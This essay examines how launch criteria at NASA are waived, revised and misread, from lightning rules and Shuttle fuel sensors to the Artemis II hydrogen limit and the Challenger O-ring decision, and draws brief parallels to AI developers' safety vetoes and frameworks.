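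Weather stopped two launch attempts before *Discovery* lifted off on July 4, as CNN's *Counting Down to Space Shuttle Discovery Launch* (2006) showed live. It landed safely on July 17. That is very weak evidence about who was right, because even if O'Connor's number was correct, 144 of 145 flights would have escaped such damage.

### What a dissent is worth without a veto

The two no-gos did not delay the launch. Hale had already decided that the risk was too high for him to accept alone, and the dissent made it harder for anyone to treat that risk as routine. It also obliged Griffin to explain in public why he was overruling his own safety chief. His explanation included conditions that others could check later: only a few flights, a redesign under way and a rescue Shuttle in preparation. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch in 1986, by contrast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer,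 Morton Thiokol, argued in a teleconference against flying, and the officials who gave the final "go" never heard about their objections.

Griffin opposed giving every participant a veto. He said that if NASA stood down whenever anybody was unhappy, it would not need an Administrator. A simple calculation gives his view some support. If 25 managers each have a 2 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a sound launch, and their errors are independent, requiring unanimity would stop about 40 percent of sound launches. Managers would soon learn to keep small doubts to themselves.

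An organisation can compromise between giving everyone a veto and giving no one a veto. It can give a veto to only one or two positions, or let a "no-go" stand until a more senior official overrules it in writing, with reasons. AI companies make a similar choice when they decide whether a safety team can block a release or only object to it. The case for a veto is strongest when the person making the decision is also under the most pressure to proceed. Griffin was responsible for both the station's schedule and the crew's safety, and he argued that this was why he should be the one to weigh them. It also meant that the final decision belonged to someone with a stake in the schedule.

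A veto can also make people less candid. A safety chief might hesitate to say "no-go" on a close call if it would ground the fleet for most of a year, and O'Connor did consider this one close. Because he could object without stopping the flight, he could say what he thought of the ramps. Without a veto, the danger is that managers get used to overruling objections. That was not yet a habit in 2006. When asked about earlier reviews, Hale could recall at least one other no-go recommendation, from the manager of a single subsystem. If every review had produced two, they would have attracted much less attention.

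The form of the answer also caused trouble. One reporter told Griffin that an editor in New York would never understand how officials could recommend "no-go" and still be content to fly. O'Connor and Scolese were answering two questions, whether the tank met the standard and whether the mission should proceed anyway. NASA's certificate had a single printed sentence for both, so they had to cross it out and write their own. Separate lines would have shown how many other managers also thought the tank fell short but were willing to fly.

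A dissenter who is overruled can still resign. O'Connor had resigned over safety once before, in the 1990s, according to Michigan Public (2006). This time he told reporters he was not going to "throw down" his badge. Griffin had heard the whole argument and understood the engineering, and O'Connor was satisfied that Griffin knew what he was accepting.

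## How launch criteria are waived, revised and misread

When Griffin let *Discovery* fly in 2006, he accepted the foam risk for that mission but did not change the standard that the tank had failed. His decision worked much like a *waiver*, which is formal permission to launch without meeting a stated requirement. A *revision* changes the requirement itself, for later launches as well. In a *misreading*, a launch team wrongly believes it has met a requirement.

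Waivers, revisions and misreadings can look the same from outside, because in each case a rocket lifts off in conditions that the rules seemed to forbid. In the records, a waiver has a signature and a reason, and a revision has a change number and a new limit. A misreading usually leaves no record, because the people involved thought they were complying, and it may be noticed only if the rocket is lost.

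### Apollo 12: a rule about the wrong lightning

On November 14, 1969, Apollo 12 lifted off in the rain, and lightning hit it twice in the first minute. The first strike disconnected the fuel cells that powered the command module. The second upset its guidance platform, which kept track of the direction the spacecraft was pointing. The Saturn V rocket stayed on course because its separate guidance system kept working. In Houston, flight controller John Aaron remembered seeing similar garbled telemetry in an earlier test and suggested a switch setting that restored the readings. The crew reconnected the fuel cells and, once in orbit, realigned the platform.

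The strikes might also have damaged the parachute system, which nobody could test in flight. But the astronauts would need the parachutes whether they came home at once or went to the Moon first, so this worry was no reason to turn back. They landed on the Moon five days after launch.

The Apollo 12 launch team had read its weather rule correctly and followed it. The rule forbade a launch through a cumulonimbus, the type of cloud that produces thunderstorms, but it dealt only with natural lightning. A climbing rocket and its hot exhaust form an electrical conductor hundreds of feet long. The electric field in a cloud becomes much stronger at the ends of that conductor, and it can set off a discharge in a cloud that would have produced no lightning by itself. NASA concluded that Apollo 12 had triggered its own lightning, and added restrictions on flying through other kinds of cloud.

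### Atlas-Centaur 67: no proof of danger, no proof of safety

On March 26, 1987, NASA launched an Atlas-Centaur rocket carrying a Navy communications satellite through heavy cloud. About 48 seconds into the flight, the rocket triggered cloud-to-ground lightning. According to *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident*, the current induced a false signal in the wiring of the guidance computer. The computer swiveled the engine nozzles, and the rocket swung off course and broke up.

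Busse, a NASA flight assurance director who headed the review board, at first thought the launch team had kept to its restrictions. One prohibited liftoff if there was lightning within five miles of the pad. In the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*, Busse said instruments had recorded a strike 16 minutes before launch, but it was 17.8 miles away. Three weeks after the accident, UPI (1987) reported that the weather had "technically" been acceptable under the rocket's guidelines, and that instruments had shown a high potential for electrical activity before liftoff.

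The formal investigation, however, found "no convincing evidence" that the launch team had met an important criterion, avoiding potential electrical hazards, according to FAS's *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*. The investigators also recommended rewriting any directives that were ambiguous about launch team members' duties.

Busse's early statement and the final finding can both be accurate. Nobody had detected lightning within five miles, but nobody had shown that the cloud was electrically safe to fly through either. A team that only asks whether anyone has found a violation will launch when it knows too little to find one, whereas a team that requires proof that there is no violation will wait. The five-mile limit may have made it easier to ask the wrong question, whether anyone had found a violation, because anyone could check the distance. Judging the hazard from the cloud required someone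 to interpret the instruments and a clear understanding of whose job that was.

Apollo 12 should have prepared NASA for this, because it had shown 17 years earlier that a rocket can trigger lightning where there is none. NASA changed its rules after that flight, but the people on console in 1987 still had to know what the rules were for, and a distant thunderstorm is much easier to picture than a charged cloud that could produce lightning when a rocket flies through it.

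### The rewritten weather rules

The Shuttle criteria proposed in 1988, which the National Academies reprint, settled the burden of proof in their opening sentence. The launch weather officer had to have "clear and convincing evidence" that the launch would violate none of the lightning limits. If the radar failed or an aircraft could not measure the height of the cloud tops, the officer could no longer give a "go" on the grounds that nothing looked wrong. These are the main limits:

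| Hazard | Do not launch if |
|---|---|
| Lightning | Any occurred within 10 nautical miles of the pad or flight path in the last 30 minutes, unless the weather that caused it has moved farther away |
| Electric field | The one-minute average at the ground exceeded 1,000 volts per metre within 5 miles of the pad in the last 15 minutes |
| Thick cloud layer | The flight path crosses a layer at least 4,500 feet deep, any part of which is between 0 and −20°C |
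| Tall cumulus cloud | The flight path passes within 5 miles of a cloud whose top is above the −10°C level, or within 10 miles if it is above the −20°C level |
| Thunderstorm | The flight path passes within 10 miles of the cloud, including its spreading top |

The limits use temperature because clouds build up much of their charge where ice particles and very cold water droplets collide, mostly at temperatures somewhat below freezing. A forecaster can use a weather balloon to find the heights where those temperatures occur. The electric field limit is more direct, because instruments called field mills measure the field at the ground. The limit was about ten times the usual fair-weather reading of around 100 volts per metre.

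The criteria also limited when a high field reading could be explained away. Smoke and ground fog can cause a high reading when there is no danger from lightning. The weather officer could disregard a reading on these grounds only if smoke or fog was clearly responsible and there were no clouds within 10 miles.

The "good sense rule" followed these limits. Two rockets had already flown into lightning that the launch teams did not expect, so it would have been odd to assume that the new list was complete. The rule did not allow a launch that the limits forbade.

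NASA's *NSTS 16007 Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, in the edition that applied from mission STS-129 in 2009, states that the Shuttle's weather constraints "shall not be waived". The same edition has more exceptions than the 1988 text. For example, an electric field between 1,000 and 1,500 volts per metre no longer always stopped a launch. It was acceptable if all the clouds within 10 miles were transparent, or if their tops were warmer than 5°C and they had not been part of a tall, cold cloud in the last three hours.

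The rule on small cumulus clouds changed in a similar way. In 1988 a rocket could not fly through one whose top rose above the 5°C level. In the later edition, it could fly through a cloud with a top between the 5°C and −5°C levels if the cloud was not producing rain, a working field mill was within two miles of the centre of its top, and the nearby electric field had stayed within a narrow range for 15 minutes.

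So NASA stopped allowing waivers and wrote the exceptions into the rule, where specialists could work them out without a rocket waiting to launch. Meteorologists could then allow some launches that the cruder limits of 1988 would have stopped unnecessarily. But the text also became complicated enough to misread. It includes a warning that its definitions are a critical part of the constraints, and a weather officer has to distinguish an "anvil cloud" from a "debris cloud" before knowing which limit applies.

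The temperature criteria also set out in advance how a launch could go ahead after a violation, so nobody had to argue on the day about whether the hardware had warmed up enough. If the air at the pad stayed too cold for more than 30 minutes, the launch was off unless a calculation showed that the vehicle had recovered. The calculation added up, in five-minute steps, the heat lost to cold air and the heat later regained from warmer air and daylight. The launch could go ahead once the total was above zero.

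Two stricter limits applied before fuelling. The average temperature over the previous 24 hours had to be at least 41.3°F, and the temperature could not have dropped below 33°F at any time. The 33°F limit is the freezing point plus one degree for instrument error. The background note says that neither limit is based on a particular part's tolerance. NASA chose conservative numbers so that no contractor would have to do a thermal analysis in real time before the tank was filled.

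Changes to the lightning limits go through people who do not run the launch. Under NASA's current standard, the agency develops the limits with the Space Force and the FAA, using published research and the work of a Lightning Advisory Panel of outside scientists. Military forecasters then apply them. *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, by Roeder and McNamara, describes evaluating and forecasting the limits as a major part of the 45th Weather Squadron's support for launches from Florida. The scientific reasons for the limits are in a separate technical paper, which may lag behind the latest limits, according to the standard, so a forecaster could be reading the rationale for a rule that has since changed.

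### The Shuttle's fuel sensors

Four sensors near the bottom of the Shuttle's hydrogen tank detected when the fuel was almost gone. On a normal flight, the computers shut down the engines when the vehicle reached the right speed, with some fuel left over. The sensors were the backup in case a leak or a weak engine used too much hydrogen. An engine that ran out of hydrogen while oxygen was still flowing could overheat and destroy itself, so the computers were programmed to shut the engines down when two sensors read dry.

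A sensor that *failed wet* would keep indicating fuel in an empty tank, while one that *failed dry* would indicate an empty tank when there was still fuel and could help shut down healthy engines too early.

NASA originally allowed a launch with three of the four sensors working. After the *Challenger* accident, it reviewed its criteria and began to require all four, because a fault in one electronics unit could disable two sensors together. Engineers later changed the electronics to remove this weakness, so by 2005 the original reason for the four-sensor criterion had gone, but the criterion remained. Recording the rationale for a criterion is supposed to reveal such cases.

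On July 13, 2005, the launch team scrubbed STS-114, the first flight after *Columbia*, because one of four sensors read "wet" in a countdown test when it should have read "dry". The sensors had also malfunctioned in an earlier fuelling test. Engineers searched for the fault for almost two weeks but could not identify it. Managers agreed in advance to launch even if the same sensor failed again in the same way, but on July 26 all four worked and *Discovery* launched.

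NASA faced the same decision before STS-121 the next summer. Bergin's *Waiver issued in event of ECO sensor failure* describes a plan that covered a single sensor failing wet. If that happened on the first attempt, engineers would run tests and stand down. If the same sensor failed wet on the second attempt and the other three worked, the launch could go ahead. If a single sensor failed dry, or more than one failed either way, NASA would end the attempt and not try again within a day or two.

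The waiver was narrow, and managers had it before anyone saw a bad reading. NASA had also replaced the tank's hydrogen sensors, because many of the old ones appeared to come from a bad batch. But engineers still did not know what had gone wrong in 2005. The possible locations they listed included the sensors, the wiring and connectors in the tank and the orbiter, and the box that processed the signals.

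The waiver's supporters argued that three sensors would be enough even if another failed, and that a second fuelling without new problems would increase confidence in them. They estimated that, with one sensor out for an unknown reason, the chance of losing the crew and vehicle was less than 1 in 1,000.

A propulsion group at the Johnson Space Center wanted to keep the four-sensor requirement. It also estimated the risk of flying with three sensors and an unexplained fault at about 1 in 1,000, but it compared that number with a different one. The group put the risk nearer 1 in 1,000,000 if all four sensors worked, or if engineers had identified the fault and knew that it would not affect the other sensors. It also had data suggesting that repeated cooling did not make the sensors more reliable, and that faulty crimped connections could change their resistance unpredictably from one fuelling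 to the next. These data weakened the case for treating a second fuelling as a useful test.

A rough calculation shows how an unexplained fault can matter so much. Suppose that each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of failing wet, and that 1 flight in 100 needs the sensors. With one already broken, the backup is useless if at least two of the other three also fail. If they fail independently, the chance is

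(3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ = 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000.

The risk to the flight is a hundredth of that, or 3 in 1,000,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that whatever broke the first sensor will also disable the rest, the backup fails about 10 percent of the time it is needed, and the risk to the flight rises to about 1 in 1,000. The hardware is the same in both cases, and most of the added danger comes from not knowing why the first sensor failed.

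The team did not need the waiver for STS-121. In September 2006, a sensor failed before the launch of STS-115, and NASA scrubbed for a day. The sensor then worked normally, and the Shuttle launched with the failure still unexplained.

The fault returned in December 2007, when *Atlantis* was on the pad for STS-122. By then the criteria allowed a launch with three working sensors, but on December 6 two of the four gave false readings and the team scrubbed. Managers tightened the criterion to require all four for the next attempt, on December 9, but one sensor failed and the team scrubbed again. During a fuelling test later that month, engineers traced the fault to the connector that carried the wiring for all four sensors through the tank wall. At very low temperatures, gaps opened between its pins and sockets. Technicians soldered the pins in place, and *Atlantis* launched in February 2008.

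The connector was the sort of shared fault that the propulsion group had worried about. Replacing the sensors could not have fixed it, and the three sensors meant to protect a crew after one failure all depended on it. The supporters of the 2006 waiver had treated a repeat of a familiar failure as reassuring, when it should also have suggested that the fault was still there. The waiver was not necessarily reckless, because a 1 in 1,000 risk was small beside the other risks of a Shuttle flight.

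### The hydrogen limit for Artemis

The Space Launch System, the rocket NASA uses for its Artemis missions to the Moon, also burns liquid hydrogen. The fuel enters through a fitting at the base of the rocket that must seal at −253°C and then separate at liftoff. Some hydrogen leaks into a cavity around the fitting, and sensors measure its concentration there. If enough collects and mixes with air, it can burn or explode.

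For Artemis I, the launch team worked to a hydrogen limit of 4 percent, about the lowest concentration that will burn in air. Hydrogen leaks at a fitting interrupted several fuelling tests and forced NASA to call off a launch attempt in September 2022. The uncrewed mission flew that November.

Before Artemis II, NASA raised the hydrogen limit to 16 percent. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson explained why in February 2026, after a practice countdown had run into the same problem. In a briefing reported by Aerospace America, she said an outside test agency had added hydrogen to find the point at which it would ignite, and could not ignite it at 16 percent.

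This is the right type of evidence because it bears on the reason for the limit. The old number was a general property of hydrogen in air, and nobody had derived it from the fitting. A cavity with little oxygen may well be safe at a higher concentration. But a mixture with 16 percent hydrogen burns easily in open air, so the result applies to the pad only if the test reproduced the gases, temperatures and ignition sources there.

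NASA has made this kind of mistake before. Hydrogen leaks grounded the Shuttle fleet for months in 1990, a period veterans at Kennedy called "the summer of hydrogen". Aerospace America recounts that the supplier had been testing its seals with liquid nitrogen, which is warmer than liquid hydrogen and has larger molecules, so seals that passed the test still leaked on the pad.

The number of trials also matters. A mixture that ignites one time in ten still has about a 4 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 30) of not igniting in 30 attempts. Margin matters too. The Shuttle's cold-weather limit added a degree to the freezing point in case the thermometer was wrong. By Blackwell-Thompson's description, 16 percent was both a concentration engineers had tested and the point at which the team had to stop, so there would be room for a bad sensor or a sudden surge only if the true ignition point was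 higher.

The new limit let the team fill the tank completely in the February rehearsal. On the afternoon of February 2, leak readings went over the limit and the team stopped the flow of hydrogen twice, according to NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* (2026). They let the equipment warm up so that the seals could settle, then tried again, a technique they had learned on Artemis I. AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026) put the leak at 12 to 14 percent while the team managed it, so they would have had to stop under the old limit of 4 percent.

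Then, during the practice countdown, the team pressurized the tank as it would before a launch. The concentration quickly rose above 16 percent, and the automatic sequencer stopped the clock with 5 minutes 15 seconds left. The team drained the tank, and NASA gave up its February launch dates. Nobody publicly proposed going a little above 16 percent to finish the rehearsal.

Much of the criticism concerned the leak. *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* (Dinner, 2026) asked why a problem that had delayed Artemis I for months had returned in the same place. Among NASA's managers, John Honeycutt said that ground tests could be only so realistic and that the leak had "caught us off guard", while Amit Kshatriya suspected vibration from the rocket's slow journey to the pad. Blackwell-Thompson pointed out that a valve and a hose NASA had redesigned after Artemis I did not leak this time, which Axios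 also reported in *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026). Jacob Leachman, who runs a hydrogen research centre at Washington State University, blamed decades of underinvestment in basic research into how materials behave at cryogenic temperatures.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, defended the rehearsal as a way to find problems before a flight. By the end of the month he was more critical. The Space Review quotes him saying that launching such a complex rocket every three years was "not a path to success". A long gap between launches gives engineers time to run tests, but it leaves the launch team with little practice and few chances to check whether a repair worked.

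The recurring leak makes the higher limit look worse than the ignition tests alone would suggest, because a team that can tolerate four times as much hydrogen has less reason to fix the seal. But NASA kept working on the hardware, which makes it easier to believe that it raised the limit because of the physics. Technicians replaced two seals, and in a second rehearsal on February 19 the concentration "remained under allowable limits", NASA (2026) reported. For Artemis III the agency is adding a fitting with two seals, according to Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026).

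### Judging a change to a limit

The date of a change is the easiest thing to check. NASA raised the hydrogen limit before the Artemis II rocket's first fuelling, and wrote the sensor waiver before the STS-121 countdown. In both cases managers made the decision without knowing what the instruments would show. If the launch team had raised the limit to 16 percent on the afternoon of February 2, while the sensors were reading 14, the same ignition tests would have been much less convincing, because someone would have chosen to look for them after seeing the readings.

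Changing a limit early does not by itself justify the change, because managers may already have a good idea of which limit will hold up a launch. After Artemis I, managers knew that hydrogen leaks on the next rocket might exceed the 4 percent limit. The change also needs new evidence about the danger the limit guards against, such as an ignition test. A run of successful launches under a looser limit is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that 114 Shuttle flights were weaker evidence about the foam than Griffin suggested. The cost of another delay may be a good reason to accept a risk, but it does not show that the risk is smaller.

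It also helps if the people who supply the evidence do not need the launch to happen. The Lightning Advisory Panel's scientists have no payload waiting to launch. For the hydrogen limit, an outside agency ran the tests, but NASA, which was waiting to fly, interpreted the results. In 2006 the Shuttle programme had a dissenting analysis from its own propulsion engineers, who had asked it to find the fault or rule out a shared cause. The programme could have made the waiver depend on doing so.

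It is harder to establish whether NASA would have made the same change with no launch waiting. Kshatriya said in February 2026 that there was no pressure to launch, but ClickOrlando (2026) noted that meeting a presidential order to land astronauts on the Moon by 2028 depended on Artemis II. Still, it would be unfair to hold the timing against every revision, because people usually notice that a limit is too strict when it stops a launch.

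One substitute is to ask whether the review could have gone the other way. Suppose the outside agency had ignited hydrogen at 3 percent in a copy of the cavity. If NASA was looking for the right limit, it would have lowered the limit from 4 percent and accepted even more scrubs. Keeping 4 percent despite that result would mean it was only looking for permission to raise it. Engineers can make this easier to judge by writing down, before the test, which results would lead them to raise the limit, lower it or leave it unchanged.

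Regular reviews of launch criteria and of the limits in AI developers' safety frameworks would help too, since they would also catch criteria that are too loose to have ever stopped anything. A hurried change is less worrying when it tightens a limit than when it loosens one. In December 2007, managers raised the number of working sensors required for launch from three to four. A launch was waiting and they had only three days to decide, but a mistake would only have delayed the launch, whereas a mistake in loosening the requirement could have killed the crew.

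Managers also need to check how often they have granted a waiver before. A waiver is supposed to cover an exceptional launch, and the people who approve it usually examine only that launch. If they approve the same waiver every time, they have revised the limit without the analysis a revision would require. NASA's managers did this with a constraint on the Shuttle's booster seals, which they waived for one flight after another until *Challenger* was lost.

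## The Challenger launch decision

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand solid-fuel booster and burned into the external tank. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. Their managers withdrew the advice after a long argument with NASA.

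A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) attributes the loss to the destruction of the seals in that joint. The Commission also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of Thiokol's advice. NASA had hundreds of launch criteria, but none set a minimum temperature for the joint.

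### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a steel tube about 12 feet across. Thiokol shipped it in four fuel-filled segments, and workers at Kennedy stacked them. The joints they made there were called field joints. At each one, a steel tongue on the upper segment fitted into a U-shaped slot on the segment below, and 177 steel pins held the two together. Two thin rubber O-rings ran around the joint to keep the gas in. The primary ring was meant to seal the joint, and the secondary was a backup. Putty shielded them from burning propellant at about 5,800°F.

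When the booster lit, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring across its groove and squeeze it into the gap between the steel parts. The ring had to move quickly, because the same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap. Thiokol's engineers thought that the secondary ring could take over if the primary failed within the first 170 milliseconds, but that it had only a slight chance of sealing after 330 milliseconds.

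In a 1977 test, pressurised water opened the gap by as much as 0.052 inches, although the designers had expected pressure to close it. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it might cause a catastrophe. He drafted two memos for his superior to sign, and in the second he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

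Cold stiffens the rubber, so the O-ring moves more slowly and springs back less as the gap opens. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at about the speed a real joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. The test was harsher than a launch in one respect, since no gas was pushing the ring into place, but a real joint had less than a second to seal.

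### How erosion became acceptable

In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. Nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight.

A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. They changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R, where the R stands for "redundant", to Criticality 1. The joint no longer met a programme requirement that the vehicle be able to survive any single failure, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, who had been a flight director on Apollo 13 and was by then managing the Shuttle programme, told the Rogers Commission that he had approved the waiver assuming that most flights would have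 two working seals. Other managers assumed the same, so the new rating did little to change their confidence in the joint.

After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held pressure, a margin of about 5 percent. Marshall concluded in its problem record that the erosion was no reason to stop launches. Later tests raised the tolerable cut to 0.125 inches. The calculation applied only to a ring that had already sealed, not to one that sealed late or never sealed.

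NASA's leak test was increasing O-ring erosion. After stacking each joint, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to see if they leaked. The putty could hold the pressure itself and hide a bad ring, so they raised the test pressure enough to blow through it. This left holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the O-ring during launch. Engineers at both organisations knew this and accepted more erosion in return for a more reliable test.

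On January 24, 1985, the Shuttle flew mission STS-51-C with O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring. Boisjoly, who inspected the parts, said the grease between the rings had turned "jet black". Thiokol told Marshall in February that cold had made the leak more likely, that the next flight might have the same problem, and that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall took 18 pages on the problem to an intermediate review, but these were cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature by the time of the top-level review.

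### A launch constraint, waived six times

In June 1985 inspectors took apart a booster that had flown in April on mission STS-51-B. In the joint between the motor and its nozzle, the primary O-ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and the secondary O-ring had eroded by 0.032 inches. In response, Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal *launch constraint* on all later flights. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not recur on the coming flight.

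Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint required presenting the latest evidence at each readiness review and showing that it was still within NASA's experience. He also explained the April failure by saying that the leak test on that nozzle had used a lower pressure, so the putty could have concealed a ring that was faulty from the start. Later nozzles were tested at the higher pressure.

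This explanation may well have been right for that nozzle. But the constraint did not cover the field joints, where Thiokol considered the backup ring less dependable. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why not, Mulloy said he had not really thought about it, but believed the reason was that erosion of a secondary ring was new and more serious. Ride suggested that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too. Mulloy answered with his explanation about the leak test, and added that the field joints were already getting the higher pressure.

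NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the Shuttle programme's management in Houston. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring constraint, or of its waivers, in any readiness review briefing. In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering asked for old problems to be closed, and Thiokol sent a letter with its reasons for closing the O-ring problem. Rogers later asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had recommended closing a problem his team was still trying to fix, and Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the idea, but on January 23, 1986, the staff who ran Marshall's tracking system marked the problem closed by mistake. When *Challenger* launched five days later, the constraint no longer appeared in the tracking system, and Mulloy believed he had waived it.

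Some of Thiokol's engineers had meanwhile become frightened. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Robert Ebeling, who managed the assembly of the motors, began an October report with "HELP!" and complained that other departments were delaying the team working on the seals. He told his colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had a solution. He later told the Commission that he had voiced this concern, but "not to the right people".

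In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials at NASA headquarters in detail about the erosion. They recommended faster work on a fix but said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the erosion history they presented was serious enough to require action before the next flight.

### January 27: the forecast and the first advice

At 12:36 p.m. on January 27, managers called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. They asked everyone whether they could try again at 9:38 the next morning, and nobody reported an obstacle. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he had checked the boosters' cold-weather launch criteria. These covered the batteries for the recovery equipment and the fuel modules for the steering system, and neither seemed likely to get too cold.

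At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team heard that the temperature at the pad would be in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about 11 hours. The team discussed frozen drains, fire hoses and safety showers, but not the O-rings.

One of Mulloy's managers had asked a Thiokol representative whether the cold worried the company, and the question reached Utah, where Thiokol built the motors. Ebeling called a meeting at about 2:30, and the engineers were alarmed. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, who ran the motor project for Thiokol and was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald got a forecast of 22°F at dawn and 26°F at liftoff. He told Ebeling that engineers, not programme managers, should make this decision and should be ready to name the lowest temperature at which they would launch.

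The first conference call began at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle projects office, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who had succeeded Lunney as Shuttle programme manager, but Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to. At about 7 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy went to the motel room of Marshall's director, William Lucas, and told him about Thiokol's concern.

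The main call started at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people at three sites. Thiokol's engineers went through charts they had prepared that afternoon, some of them handwritten. They argued that cold would make the primary O-ring seal more slowly, and that by then the secondary might no longer work as a backup. Somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. In his account, published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalled saying that he had been trying to get more data since October, and that Thiokol's general manager gave him a scolding look. Lund then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on STS-51-C.

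### The argument and the caucus

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, said he could not recommend a launch either.

NASA's managers had some reasonable technical objections. The second-worst soot had appeared on mission STS-61-A in October 1985, at 75°F. Thiokol had fired motors on the ground at around 40°F with no damage. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed under pressure, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. Reinartz also thought that Thiokol had certified the whole motor for 40°F to 90°F, which was hard to reconcile with a 53°F limit.

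McDonald replied that technicians had filled the holes in the putty by hand before the ground firings, which nobody could do on a booster at the pad. Boisjoly pointed out that the soot from the 53°F flight was much blacker than the soot from the 75°F flight and covered more of the joint.

Mulloy also objected to Thiokol's timing. In notes that the Rogers Commission published, McDonald recorded him saying that launch commit criteria are set beforehand and that Thiokol could not establish a new one at that point. According to widely reported testimony, Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the commission that he might have used some of those words. He said his point was that Thiokol wanted to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights under the existing ones.

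A permanent limit of 53°F would have been a nuisance, because NASA hoped to fly 24 times a year and often launched on cool mornings. But the decision that night was about one flight. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, estimated that it would be warm enough to launch on the morning of January 30, two days after the planned date.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took half an hour. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, another seal specialist, argued against launching. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad of paper in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and none of the engineers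 outside management spoke in favour of launching.

While the line was muted, McDonald, who was at Kennedy, kept arguing. He asked how NASA could launch below 40°F if that was the motor's certified minimum. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which would be 55°F. McDonald thought this was ridiculous, because that much propellant would barely cool even if the steel and rubber around it froze.

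At 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. He said that the cold was a concern but that the data were inconclusive, that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and sent it by fax, with no minimum temperature.

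After the call, McDonald told the NASA managers that if he were launch director he would cancel, because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad and the storm in which the booster recovery ships were struggling. They told him these were not his problems. But at about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz did telephone Aldrich about the ships. A launch criterion for weather in the recovery area required them to discuss any violation with Aldrich, though it left the decision open. The likely loss was about $1 million of parachutes and other parts. Neither man mentioned the O-rings, because no criterion required it and Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level.

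### January 28: ice on the pad

NASA could not drain the pad's water pipes so close to a launch, so workers had left the taps running slowly to keep the pipes from freezing. By 2 a.m. ice covered the launch tower, including the route to the baskets the crew would have used to escape a fire.

At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold, but that the discussion had ended in agreement to launch. Lucas saw the fax and did not pass anything on. He later said he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the flight.

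Between 7 and 9 a.m., an inspection team measured the vehicle's surface temperature with an infrared thermometer, which read about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. There was no launch criterion for surface temperature, and the team's leader, Charles Stevenson, told the Rogers Commission that he had not reported the readings because they had not crossed any limit.

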